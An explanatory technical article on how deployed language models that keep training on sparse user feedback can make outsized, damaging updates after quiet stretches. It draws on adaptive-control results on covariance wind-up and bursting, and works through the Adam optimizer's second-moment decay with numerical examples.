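# Stability risks when deployed models are updated continually from sparse feedback

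## How a deployed model learns from feedback, and what a quiet stretch leaves behind

Continual updating means repeatedly changing the weights of a deployed machine-learning model, using data that comes in while people use it. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Companies train most language models before release, then leave the weights alone until the next release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this approach "train-then-fix" and argue that a system which still receives a measurable reward after release should keep learning from it.

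User feedback is sparse, meaning that few interactions carry information about whether the model did well. Sooner or later there is a quiet stretch, a long run of updates or interactions with little or no informative signal. When a clear reaction finally arrives, the training procedure may respond to it far too strongly, and the reaction may not be honest. This can lead to a catastrophic update, which is one update, or a short run of them, that sharply damages a model that had been working.

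### One update cycle

A student asks an assistant for help with a maths problem. The answer is correct but full of bold type and numbered lists. The student does not want the homework to look machine-written, so they ask for the answer again in plain sentences. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns from exchanges like this one and tested it with a language model playing the student.

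The server that runs the assistant logs the exchange. Real interactions rarely come with a score, as Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, so something has to supply one. In the system of Wang and colleagues, a separate model, the judge, reads each answer together with the student's next message and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward, the number that training aims to raise. Repeating a request counts as dissatisfaction, so the over-formatted answer gets −1. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, then compares the reward with a baseline, such as the average reward for other recent answers. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages that answer.

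A system can also learn without rewards, by picking out the attempts that seem to have succeeded and training the model to reproduce them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model this way every night on its users' reactions.

One exchange is a poor guide, so the trainer collects a batch of examples and uses them all for a single update. For the student's assistant, a batch is 16 answers. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, and here a low loss goes with a high reward. From the batch, the trainer computes the gradient, which is the direction and amount each weight would have to change to alter the loss fastest. An optimizer then turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Its main setting is the learning rate, a multiplier on the size of the change, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.00001. Common optimizers also keep an optimizer state, made up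 of running averages from earlier steps that help set the size of the next one.

Many systems freeze the model's weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside them. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter is small enough that an operator could keep one for each student, and removing it restores the original model. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trains a LoRA adapter while the assistant is running and loads each new version without a restart.

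They also use replay, which means storing past examples and training on them more than once. Replay gets more use out of scarce data, but it has limits because learning from rewards works best with on-policy data, meaning examples produced by the current version of the model. An answer from fifty versions ago is evidence about that older version instead. When Fallah and colleagues let examples stay in use for 1, 5, 25 or 50 updates, performance improved up to 25 and training became unstable at 50, although another of their algorithms tolerated 50.

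The last step is release. A careful operator makes the new version pass a test, called a release gate, before it replaces the one in service, and saves the old weights to allow a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. Neither precaution is automatic. Fallah and colleagues' published algorithm puts the adapter into service right after the gradient step, without a test. The new version then answers the student's next question, and the reaction to that answer enters a later batch, so a bad update spoils some of the data that might have corrected it.

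### How often the weights change

Most providers release a new named model every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. At that pace, one training run can draw on months of feedback, staff have time to inspect the result, and a week with little feedback hardly matters.

Cursor, the company behind a popular code editor, takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its code-completion model and collect data for the next step. It releases new versions of its larger coding model as often as every five hours. It updates this often mainly to keep the data on-policy. Even then, the signal is noisy and progress takes large batches, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues acknowledge in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor has enough traffic to fill such batches, since the completion model alone handles over 400 million requests a day.

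*Jev-DLC* (2026) describes a system that updates after every reaction. Each time a user accepts or revokes a decision, the system changes a record of at most 324 bytes for that user. The language model's weights stay frozen, so strictly speaking this is not continual updating, and resetting the record restores the original behaviour. The restriction seems wise, because when an update is based on one example, there are no others to average out a mistake. In batch size, the student's assistant, with 16 answers per batch, is much closer to this system than to Cursor's.

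### How few users respond

Rating buttons produce very little feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant in the spring of 2025. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, found that users rated fewer than 2% of the reports from Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) reports that language learners rated about 3% of the automated essay comments they viewed, and that 92% of those ratings were likes. Open disapproval is even rarer. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a mainstream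 Chinese assistant. The studies count different things (turns, reports, comments, sessions), so their percentages can't be used to rank the products.

Users gain almost nothing by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) found no feedback mechanism in 8 of 40 products, and in some of the others the button appeared only when the user hovered over the answer or opened a menu. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes the raters as a self-selected group whose rated conversations may differ from ordinary use. About three-quarters of their ratings in October and November 2024 were positive.

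Sparse feedback causes the most trouble when a model learns from one person. If users rate 0.6% of turns, collecting a batch of 16 ratings takes about 2,700 turns. The average developer in the Google sample produced 97 turns in nine weeks, and at that pace would need almost five years to fill the batch. A product with hundreds of millions of requests a day would fill it almost at once, but it would still get too few ratings on failures that only a handful of users encounter.

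Because explicit feedback is sparse, developers and researchers are also interested in implicit signals, which come from what people do next. Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, compared with 65 dislikes. Nam and colleagues got a signal from about 8% of turns by reading the sentiment of follow-up messages, which would cut the developer's five years to about four months. Cursor tracks whether its model's edits stay in the user's code, and a kept edit is decent evidence that the work was good enough to build on. On Asta, clicks on links to papers predicted better than thumbs ratings whether a user would come back.

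These signals are more plentiful but less clear. A student may repeat a request because the answer failed or because they want a second version. A user may share an answer because they like it or because they want to complain about it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two sources of negative feedback besides poor answers: badly written prompts and refusals by the model. The balance of positive and negative feedback also varies by channel. Follow-up messages in the Google study were negative about seven times as often as positive, whereas the essay and Claude ratings were mostly favourable. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) deals with the ambiguity by training on a heart reaction, which is sparse but hard to misread.

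Follow-up messages can still be useful for training. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained models directly on real conversations and improved their performance on standard benchmarks without making them worse elsewhere. But noise harms some methods more than others. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) finds that online reinforcement learning takes up new facts better than the other methods it compares, but remains sensitive to noisy rewards.

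### Four kinds of quiet

A quiet stretch can mean four different things inside the training procedure, and they do not carry the same risk.

If the student goes on holiday, no batch fills and the trainer makes no updates, as with the trainer built by Fallah and colleagues whenever its store of examples falls below a set minimum. The weights and optimizer state stay the same, and stored examples remain on-policy because the model has not changed. The student may have changed, though, so the first batch after the holiday could look quite unlike the last one before it.

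Suppose the student keeps working and approves every answer. Every reward and the recent average are then +1, which makes every advantage zero. Advantages would also be zero if the student rejected every answer. Updates continue, but the gradients are near zero and the weights barely move. The optimizer's running averages shrink with each step, but an operator who watches only the model's behaviour sees nothing wrong.

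**Uninformative feedback.** Some replies don't show whether the model's answer worked, as when a student says "ok" and moves on to the next problem. In the Google study, about 75% of all turns were neutral in this way, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) likewise allows for replies that give no reliable basis for a lasting change. If the judge votes 0 on such a turn, the trainer either discards it or gets next to nothing from it. If the judge mistakes politeness for approval, updates of ordinary size teach the model the wrong thing, which makes this the only kind of quiet stretch that can do damage while it lasts. Kongsilp saw this mistake with simulated customers who thanked the agent for work that had failed.

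**Too few usable examples.** A batch may contain only a couple of clear reactions among many empty ones. If 14 of its 16 answers have an advantage of zero, the other two determine the whole update. Remedies for scarce feedback can increase this dependence on a few examples. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) studies agents that get one piece of feedback per task, and proposes that the agent make further attempts at the task when it is idle. No user evaluates those attempts, so much more training depends on the one human judgement available.

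### What has changed when the next signal arrives

When the student complains after the quiet stretch, how much the model changes depends partly on the complaint and partly on how the quiet stretch affected the trainer.

A quiet stretch may change the optimizer state. Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, divides each step by the square root of its second moment, a running average of squared gradients. A long run of tiny gradients makes this divisor small, so the next gradient of normal size can produce an outsized step. This does not happen if the trainer was idle during the stretch, because Adam updates its averages only when it takes a step.

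The scale of the rewards may have changed too. Many reinforcement-learning methods normalise rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread, so that a harsh judge and a lenient one lead to updates of similar size. When nearly all rewards are alike, the spread is small, so a lone exception becomes large. After normalisation, a single −1 among fifteen zeros is nearly four times as large as a −1 in a batch split evenly between −1 and 0.

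The weight of one example depends on its share of the batch and how often the system replays it. An accidental rating has little effect among thousands of others but makes up half the evidence when only two examples count.

These effects can compound. The complaint may be one of only two informative examples, have a reward inflated by a narrow spread, and pass through an optimizer whose averages reflect weeks of almost no feedback. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the resulting step, but it shrinks every useful step in the same proportion, so the imbalance remains.

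Catastrophic forgetting is a separate problem in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new material. A steady flow of lopsided examples is enough to cause it, even without a quiet stretch or an oversized step. Its severity varies. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) finds little forgetting when models continue training on newer web text, which overlaps with their original training data. Fallah and colleagues, with far less data and an adversary that kept changing its attacks, measured average losses of about 4 to 8 percentage points on earlier tasks. The same model can have both problems, and they may look identical on a test of old skills. Replaying old examples is a standard defence against forgetting, but it does not by itself correct an optimizer's shrunken divisor or a reward scale that has become too narrow.

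## Adaptive controllers that burst after quiet operation

Control engineers were studying overreaction after quiet operation decades before language models existed. An ordinary controller, such as a ship's simple autopilot, uses fixed settings. An adaptive controller estimates how the system responds while steering it and adjusts its settings accordingly. This helps when the response changes, for instance after a ship takes on cargo, but the controller is also learning from data that its own steering produces.

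Suppose an autopilot needs to know how fast a ship turns for each degree of rudder. While the ship manoeuvres, every reading of rudder angle and turn rate helps the autopilot estimate this. On a straight course in calm water, the rudder hardly moves, so the readings contain almost no information about how the ship responds to it.

Engineers rule out such quiet stretches by requiring persistent excitation, which means that the inputs always vary enough to identify every parameter. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) gives the usual definition. Let φ be the regressor, the list of measured quantities that multiply the unknown parameters. The input is persistently exciting if the sum of φφᵀ over any window of some fixed length stays above a fixed positive level in every direction. The more parameters there are, the more varied the input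 must be. One sine wave is enough to identify two parameters, and white noise is enough for any number.

A constant input identifies only one combination of a system's parameters. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, simulated a system with two parameters, a and b, both equal to 0.7, and held its input constant. The steady output depends only on b/(1 + a), which is about 0.41, so a = 0 and b = 0.41 would fit the readings just as well, as would any other pair with the same ratio.

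### How the covariance winds up

Recursive least squares is a standard way to update an estimate one reading at a time. For the autopilot, θ is the estimated turn rate per degree of rudder, φ is the rudder angle and y is the measured turn rate. Each reading changes the estimate in proportion to the prediction error:

new θ = θ + K(y − φθ), where K = Pφ / (λ + φ²P)

new P = P / (λ + φ²P)

K is the gain, and P is the covariance, which measures the uncertainty in the parameter estimates and is a matrix when there are several parameters. At every step, the estimator multiplies the weight of old data by the forgetting factor λ, a number just below 1. Without forgetting (λ = 1), P shrinks towards zero as readings accumulate, and the estimator eventually fails to follow even slow changes. Goel and colleagues give a useful range of 0.99 to 0.9999 for λ and say that engineers typically find the value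 by trial and error.

When the rudder is at zero, φ and the gain are both zero, so the estimate does not change. The second equation reduces to P/λ, so every quiet step divides P by λ and P grows exponentially. This growth is called covariance wind-up, and it does not show in the ship's course.

Suppose λ = 0.98, readings arrive once per second, and the rudder angle is 1 degree whenever the ship is turning. During a long turn, P settles where λ + P = 1, so P and the gain are both 0.02. The ship then sails straight for 500 seconds. P rises to 0.02/0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 490, and the gain at the next rudder movement is 490/490.98, or about 0.998. Now suppose the estimate, 0.5 degrees per second, is correct, but a wave raises the first reading of the next turn to 0.8.

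| Quiet steps before the reading | P | Gain | Estimate after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.506 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.540 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.661 |
| 500 | 490 | 0.998 | 0.799 |

After 500 quiet steps, one noisy reading almost entirely determines the new estimate. The autopilot then steers as if the rudder were 60% more effective than it is. If the turn continues, the error shrinks quickly: the gain falls to about a half and then a third, and two accurate readings bring the estimate back to about 0.6. If the ship straightens out after that single reading, the wrong estimate remains until the next turn, and P starts growing again.

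A forgetting factor closer to 1 delays the problem. With λ = 0.99 the gain after 500 quiet steps is about 0.6, and with λ = 0.999 it is still below 0.002. But the estimator with λ = 0.999 averages over roughly 1,000 readings instead of 50, so its estimates adjust slowly after the ship takes on cargo.

With more than one parameter, wind-up can happen even while data keeps arriving. Forgetting discounts old information about every parameter, but new readings may renew only some of it. Goel and colleagues simulated an input that combined three sine waves until step 2,500 and was constant afterwards. With λ = 0.9, P then grew without limit in the direction that the constant input gave no information about.

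Johnstone, Johnson and colleagues proved in *Exponential convergence of recursive least squares with exponential forgetting factor* that the estimates converge exponentially fast when the input is persistently exciting, and found this condition "virtually necessary". Engineers are still working on how to handle inputs that don't meet it. *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation* (2025) proposes another forgetting scheme, arguing that wind-up greatly reduces robustness to noise.

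### How a controller bursts

In bursting, the estimate drifts during quiet operation, whereas in wind-up it stays the same while the gain grows. Anderson (1985) showed in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* that several widely used estimation algorithms can produce sudden, violent swings that then die away.

In Hovd and Bitmead's simulation of the system with two parameters, the estimates quickly reached values with the correct ratio, and noise then made them drift among pairs with that ratio. All these pairs predict the steady output equally well, so prediction error doesn't correct the drift. An adaptive controller also uses these estimates to choose its control inputs. Eventually they drift to values that make the control loop unstable, and the output oscillates. The oscillations give the estimator the varied data it had lacked. It relearns the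 parameters, the loop settles, and the drift begins again.

Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* reduces bursting to a loop with one parameter. The output at each step is 1.5 times the previous output, plus the control input, plus a constant offset of 0.9 that the controller's design leaves out. The target is 1. The output settles exactly on target, but the controller's estimate of the parameter settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5, because at an output of 1 the offset has the same effect as adding 0.9 to the parameter. Near this point, the controller multiplies any deviation from the target by about 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9 at each step, so deviations alternate in sign and slowly fade. With a slightly larger offset they grow instead, and the loop bursts repeatedly. During a burst the output is large enough to make the offset unimportant, so the estimate moves back towards 1.5.

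An operator who watched only the output would see nearly perfect control until shortly before each burst. *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems* (Espana and Praly, 1993) analysed a similar loop and found that the growth, correction and decay are all very short, while the drift between bursts can be very slow.

Both of these loops use a simple gradient estimator, which has no covariance to wind up, so a cap on P can't prevent all bursting. Bursts can also occur without a quiet stretch, so finding one in a log is not enough to show that quiet caused it. Åström describes another mechanism, in which sensor noise passes through the adaptation into the controller's settings. Even the simplest linear model with such random coefficients produces irregular bursts, and its variance becomes infinite once the noise in the coefficients is strong enough.

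### Tsakalis's lower bound

Even a better estimator may not avoid bursts altogether. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) proved a lower bound on the worst-case error for a broad class of estimators. The class includes algorithms that find the correct parameters when inputs are varied and readings are clean, adjust at a finite speed, and keep their estimates within a fixed range.

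In the proof's example, the estimator learns the wrong value. The autopilot allows estimates between 0.1 and 1, and the true value is 0.5. During quiet operation, the rudder moves by at most 0.01 degrees. A disturbance of at most 0.005 degrees per second, in step with those movements, makes the readings identical to those expected if the true value were 1. The estimator converges to 1, as it should given such data. When the ship then makes a 10-degree rudder turn, the autopilot predicts a turn rate of 10 degrees per second, but the actual rate is 5, an error a thousand times larger than the disturbance that caused it.

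A disturbance ten times smaller would produce the same error of 5, because rudder movements ten times smaller would lead to the same wrong estimate. The size of the worst burst depends on how large the inputs can get and how wide a range of parameters the estimator allows. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a natural disturbance would have the required shape.

A burst can occur without any disturbance if the system itself changes. If cargo alters the ship's response while the rudder is still, the readings will not show the change, and the old estimate will be wrong at the next turn. Tsakalis proved a similar lower bound for this case, which holds however slowly the parameters change.

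Any remedy that guarantees smaller bursts has to break one of the theorem's assumptions, which gives a useful test for claims of immunity. For example, a reviewer of Anderson's 1985 paper remarked that bursting doesn't occur with the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich. If that is true, those algorithms either lack one of the properties Tsakalis assumed or depend on conditions that exclude his worst case.

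Tsakalis also simulated a controller under two alternating phases. In the quiet phase, which lasted 85 time units, the target signal was small and a disturbance of at most 0.5 was present. In the active phase, which lasted 15, the target signal was large and there was no disturbance. The correct settings were 1 and −1, but each quiet phase drove the controller's settings close to 1 and 4, where the loop is unstable. A standard controller had a large burst at the start of each active phase, and the bursts did not disappear with time.

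### What the remedies cost

Capping P is the most direct protection against wind-up. In the autopilot example, a cap of 0.1 would limit the gain to about 0.09, and the wave would move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.528 instead of 0.799. However, the estimator would adapt more slowly when the ship's response really has changed. Resetting P to a standard value from time to time also stops it growing indefinitely, but discards its information about which parameters are well estimated.

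Neither measure prevents drift. Hovd and Bitmead capped P at 0.0001 in a simulated controller with five unknown parameters, using a target signal that varied enough to identify only four of the five. The parameter estimates still drifted over nearly two million samples, although control was good after a short, very poor start.

Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, limit P through the forgetting rule itself. Ordinary forgetting multiplies 1/P by λ at every step and adds φ². Their version also adds a small constant, δ. During a quiet stretch, 1/P then falls towards δ/(1 − λ) instead of zero, so P can't rise above (1 − λ)/δ if it starts below that level.

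They prove that P stays between fixed limits with or without persistent excitation. The estimation error shrinks exponentially when there is persistent excitation. Otherwise it may persist, but it stays small if it starts small. Ordinary forgetting has no such guarantee without excitation. The proofs leave out noise, so the evidence on noisy readings comes from simulations.

Shin and Lee simulated wing rock, a side-to-side rolling motion of aircraft with sharply swept wings. The estimator updated its estimates of six parameters 100 times a second, with λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The parameters changed after 50 seconds, and noise began after 60, when there was little other excitation. Ordinary forgetting followed the change quickly, but its error diverged once the noise began. The new method followed the change about as fast, and its error stayed bounded. In a run without noise or parameter changes,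 ordinary forgetting still diverged after the excitation ended at around 30 seconds, but the new method did not.

The reaction can be large even when it is bounded. Those settings allow P to reach 1, so for a single parameter with a regressor of 1, one reading after a long quiet stretch would move the estimate halfway to the new value. Raising δ to 0.19 would cut this to 5% of the distance, while lowering the gain in normal operation only from 0.01 to 0.0084. That seems a good trade where false readings are common, but less so where the system often changes during quiet stretches.

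Directional forgetting discounts old information only where new data can replace it. With the rudder at zero, the autopilot would forget nothing, P would stay at 0.02, and the wave would move the estimate by 0.006. Goel and colleagues recommend a version of this method because it keeps P from diverging when excitation is lost. But if the ship's response changed during the quiet stretch, P is still as small as if all the readings were recent, so the estimator corrects itself slowly. Shin and Lee tested two directional methods. Both stayed bounded under noise, but neither recovered from the parameter change in the ten seconds before the noise began. Some directional methods can also let P fall to zero for certain combinations of parameters, and the estimator then stops learning about those combinations.

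A dead zone counters drift by stopping updates whenever the prediction error is below a threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, the threshold was 0.6, just above the largest disturbance, and the bursts became much smaller. The controller also stopped correcting real errors, so its tracking error in the active phases peaked at close to 2, even though the disturbance was absent by then. To set the threshold, an engineer needs to know how large the disturbances can get. A dead zone also does not guarantee against large errors if the system changes undetected.

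Projection keeps the estimates inside a region the engineer believes to be safe. Tsakalis's standard controller already used projection, but the region was wide enough to include unstable settings, and a narrower one might have excluded the correct settings. Tsakalis therefore shrank the region during operation by removing parameter values that the readings had ruled out. This suppressed the later bursts without the lasting error that the dead zone caused.

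The method did not prevent the first burst, which supplied much of the information needed to shrink the region. When the simulation began with an active phase instead, the large burst did not occur, but the region stayed much larger and smaller errors persisted for longer. The method also needs a reliable limit on the noise at every moment. If the limit is wrong, the readings can rule out every possible value, and the procedure must restart.

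Another option, leakage, constantly pulls the estimates towards reference values chosen in advance. This can stop the drift but biases the estimates unless the reference values are right. Hovd and Bitmead applied the pull only in directions where the data was uninformative, and saw no drift in the same simulation of nearly two million samples. They acknowledge that a controller could still burst early on, before the estimates settle.

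Anderson suggested adding test signals with a rich mix of frequencies. An autopilot would occasionally move the rudder to test how the ship responds, though it would hold its course less accurately as a result. This directly addresses the lack of information and can reveal a real change that a dead zone or a ceiling on P would leave undetected. Tsakalis thinks the approach may be viable even if bursting is otherwise unavoidable, but sees no easy way to choose the signal's strength, because it must stand out from the disturbances without interfering much with control.

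Varied signals can still fail if they are too weak, as Espana and Praly found when the disturbance was large relative to the reference signal. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) showed that parameters can drift even under persistently exciting signals and extremely slow adaptation if too much of the signal's energy lies at frequencies where the system's response pushes the estimates the wrong way.

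Opinions differ on how much of a problem remains. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted, gives bursting as one reason, and discusses ways to prevent bursting. *Challenges of adaptive control* counts bursting among the difficulties that engineers now understand and can mitigate. The more optimistic view is reasonable for a stable system with disturbances of known size, but less convincing for a system that changes when nobody can observe the change, because Tsakalis's second bound still applies there.

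### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

Wind-up closely resembles the decay of Adam's second moment. But recursive least squares, as described here, divides P by λ at every time step, even if no useful reading arrives, whereas Adam's averages change only when the trainer makes an update. The ship on a straight course is therefore like the student who approves every answer while training continues, not the student on holiday.

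Least squares also limits the overreaction. However large P becomes, one reading can move the estimate only as far as the value that fits that reading, because the model is linear and the prediction error determines the exact step needed. But a neural network's gradient is reliable only near the current weights, so a large step can produce a model that does badly on the latest example and worse on everything else.

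Bursting depends on a feedback loop, and Espana and Praly point out that it can occur in any system whose parameters depend on signals the system itself generates. A deployed assistant that trains on replies to its own answers is such a system, but it may not recover from a burst as a controller does. A controller's sensors measure the size and direction of the error at every step, so a burst produces the data the controller uses to end it. A user of a damaged assistant may complain without indicating what a good answer would look like, or may leave, so there is no reason to expect the assistant to repair itself.

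Persistent excitation is much harder to apply to neural networks. Goel and colleagues' definition requires each window to contain at least as many independent measurements as there are parameters. An adapter with a million weights would need at least a million measurements per window, far more than one person's occasional ratings can supply. Yet networks often learn from far fewer examples than they have weights, because many different weight settings produce nearly the same behaviour. The control theorems assume a linear model with one correct set of parameters, so their guarantees and Tsakalis's bound do not apply directly to neural networks.

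The remedies from adaptive control are easier to apply to deployed models than the theorems are. A trainer can skip an update when the feedback is too weak to distinguish from noise, limit how far the weights move from a saved version, or ask users for ratings during a quiet stretch. These measures resemble dead zones, projection and test signals, respectively, and have similar drawbacks. A control engineer can sometimes calculate a safe threshold from the largest expected disturbance. Nobody has an equally firm limit on the error in user feedback, where "thanks" may be misread as approval, so operators have to set thresholds by experiment.

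## The Adam optimizer after a long run of small gradients

Adam's second moment can shrink during a long run of small gradients, much as a least-squares estimator's covariance can grow, and the next gradient then has too much influence. This could affect many systems because so many developers use Adam. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the pre-training optimizers of leading language models, and every one that developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. AdamW is Adam with an extra term that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Muon sets its steps differently, but its users still train some weights with AdamW.

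### What Adam computes

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every weight. At each step, the trainer computes the weight's gradient, g, and Adam uses it as follows:

m = β1 · (old m) + (1 − β1) · g

v = β2 · (old v) + (1 − β2) · g²

new weight = old weight − α · m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and the suggested settings are β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

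The first average, m, is the momentum. It covers roughly the last ten steps, so noise that changes direction from batch to batch mostly cancels out. The second average, v, is the second moment, which covers roughly the last thousand steps. Its square root is a typical gradient size for that weight, so dividing by √v makes the step almost independent of the scale of the gradients. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, m and √v would both be a hundred times larger and the weight would move just as far. This is useful because gradients in different layers of a network can differ by orders of magnitude, and one learning rate has to suit them all.

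Kingma and Ba compare α to the radius of a region around the current weights where the gradient is a reliable guide. The step sizes below are changes to a single weight, in units of α, which is 0.00001 for the student's assistant.

Both averages start at zero, which would distort the first steps of training. Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − β1ᵗ and v by 1 − β2ᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. After several thousand steps both divisors are practically 1, so the equations above hold as written.

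### The first step after the quiet

Suppose a weight's gradients have typically had a size of 1, with signs that vary from batch to batch, so that v is 1 and m is close to zero. If the gradients then drop to zero for n steps, each step multiplies v by 0.999. The momentum m decays much faster, by 10% per step, so the weight stays where it is and the model's behaviour does not change.

Now a single gradient of the old size arrives. The momentum becomes 0.1, the second moment becomes 0.999ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.001, and the weight moves by

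0.1 / √(0.999ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.001) units.

| Quiet steps | v after the new gradient | First step (units) | Total movement if no other gradient follows (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.0077 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 3.1 | 31 |
| No limit | 0.0010 | 3.16 | 32 |

The first step stops growing because the old value of v has decayed away and the new gradient supplies almost all of both averages. For a gradient g, m is (1 − β1)g and √v is √(1 − β2) · g, so their ratio is (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), or 3.16, whatever the size of g. After 20,000 quiet steps, even a gradient a hundred times smaller than the old ones would move the weight by 3.1 units, so a mild complaint would move it about as far as a furious one.

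Kingma and Ba give the same expression as an upper bound on the step size in "the most severe case of sparsity", when a weight's gradient has been zero at every step but the latest.

This happens only if the gradients shrink enough. If they fall to a tenth of their old size, v cannot drop below 0.01, and the first step stays below 1. If they fall to a hundredth, the first step can still reach 3.0.

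The run of small gradients also has to be long. At Cursor's pace of one step every 1.5 to 2 hours, 10,000 steps would take about two years. The student's assistant, with 16 answers per batch, would need 160,000 answers, or 6,400 if the trainer used each answer in 25 updates. It seems unlikely that gradients would stay small across a whole model for that long. Instability seems more likely to start in individual weights, because Adam keeps a separate v for each one. A weight that affects only rare topics may go thousands of steps with almost no gradient while other weights receive larger ones.

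### What happens over the following updates

The first step is only a tenth of the total movement that an isolated event causes. The momentum then falls by 10% per step while v hardly changes, so the next steps move the weight by 2.8 units, 2.6 units, and so on. The total is about 32 units, compared with 1 unit if there had been no quiet stretch. About nine-tenths of this movement happens within 22 updates, and the steps after the first require no further evidence. If the event was a polite "thanks" that the judge misread as approval, the trainer would keep pushing the weight the wrong way until the momentum ran out or new gradients opposed it.

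A lasting change has a larger effect. If large gradients with the same sign keep arriving, the momentum adjusts within a few dozen steps, while v needs thousands. The steps grow from 3.2 units to a peak of about 6.6 on the twelfth update, by which point the weight has moved 68 units. The step is still 3.2 units at the hundredth update. This movement may be in the right direction, for example if the student's preferences really have changed, but the weight can easily overshoot.

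These steps exceed the bound that Kingma and Ba gave, which is correct only for a single nonzero gradient after a run of zeros. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) proved in *SoftSignSGD(S3)* that the true maximum at the default settings is about 7.27 times the learning rate. Reaching it takes a run of gradients that share a sign and grow by 11% at every step. That is unlikely for any particular weight, but they argue that in a model with billions of weights, at least one will probably take an excessively large step.

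Many language model developers use a smaller β2. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives 0.95 to 0.98 as common values. With 0.95, v halves in about 14 steps instead of 693. The first step nears its limit after only about 100 quiet steps, but that limit is 0.45 units. An isolated event moves the weight by about 6 units in total, and a lasting gradient raises the step to at most 1.1 units. A lower β2 therefore makes the overreaction much smaller, but a much shorter quiet stretch can cause it.

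Operators who use small batches may instead be tempted to raise β2. The same paper describes the memory of Adam's averages by their half-life in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and uses 10 million tokens as an example. With batches of 16 answers of 500 tokens each, matching that half-life would require a β2 of about 0.9994, and the limit on the first step would then be 4.2 units.

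### ε and empty batches

The constant ε keeps the divisor from falling below ε. When √v is far below ε, the step is approximately m/ε, as *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) explains, so a small gradient produces a small step. Suppose a gradient of 0.0001 arrives after a very long run of near-zero gradients. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by 3.15 units, because the new gradient alone makes √v about 300 times larger than ε. With an ε of 10⁻⁵, it moves by 0.76.

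According to *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), reinforcement-learning practitioners commonly set ε to 10⁻⁵, which makes the optimizer less sensitive to sudden large gradients. But weights whose ordinary gradients are far below ε then hardly change.

A more basic safeguard is to discard any batch in which every advantage is zero, since Adam's second-moment estimate v shrinks only when Adam takes a step. But this doesn't protect weights that get no gradient from a batch that is kept, because Adam still shrinks v for those weights.

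An out-of-date second moment (v) is not always dangerous. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a language model with 60 million weights while randomly skipping updates to either v or the first moment (m) in Adam. Skipping updates to v gradually worsened the final loss, whereas skipping updates to m was far more destabilising. However, informative gradients kept arriving throughout the experiment, so it shows how much harm a lagging v does in steady training, which is a gentler test than a sudden return of large gradients.

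### Loss spikes in large training runs

The evidence that this happens in practice comes mainly from loss spikes, which are sharp rises in the training loss that usually subside. In *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) studied them in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, with up to about a billion weights. Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. Lowering β2 removed them, though lowering it too far slowed learning.

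They traced the spikes to what they call the "stuck-in-the-past" scenario, in which some weights have had tiny gradients for a long time and suddenly get a larger one. To detect it, they computed the following for each layer:

RMS = √(average of g²/v over the layer's weights)

If v is up to date, this value is close to 1. In the worked example above, if every weight in a layer had received only small gradients for 10,000 steps, the value would be about 31 when the new gradient arrived.

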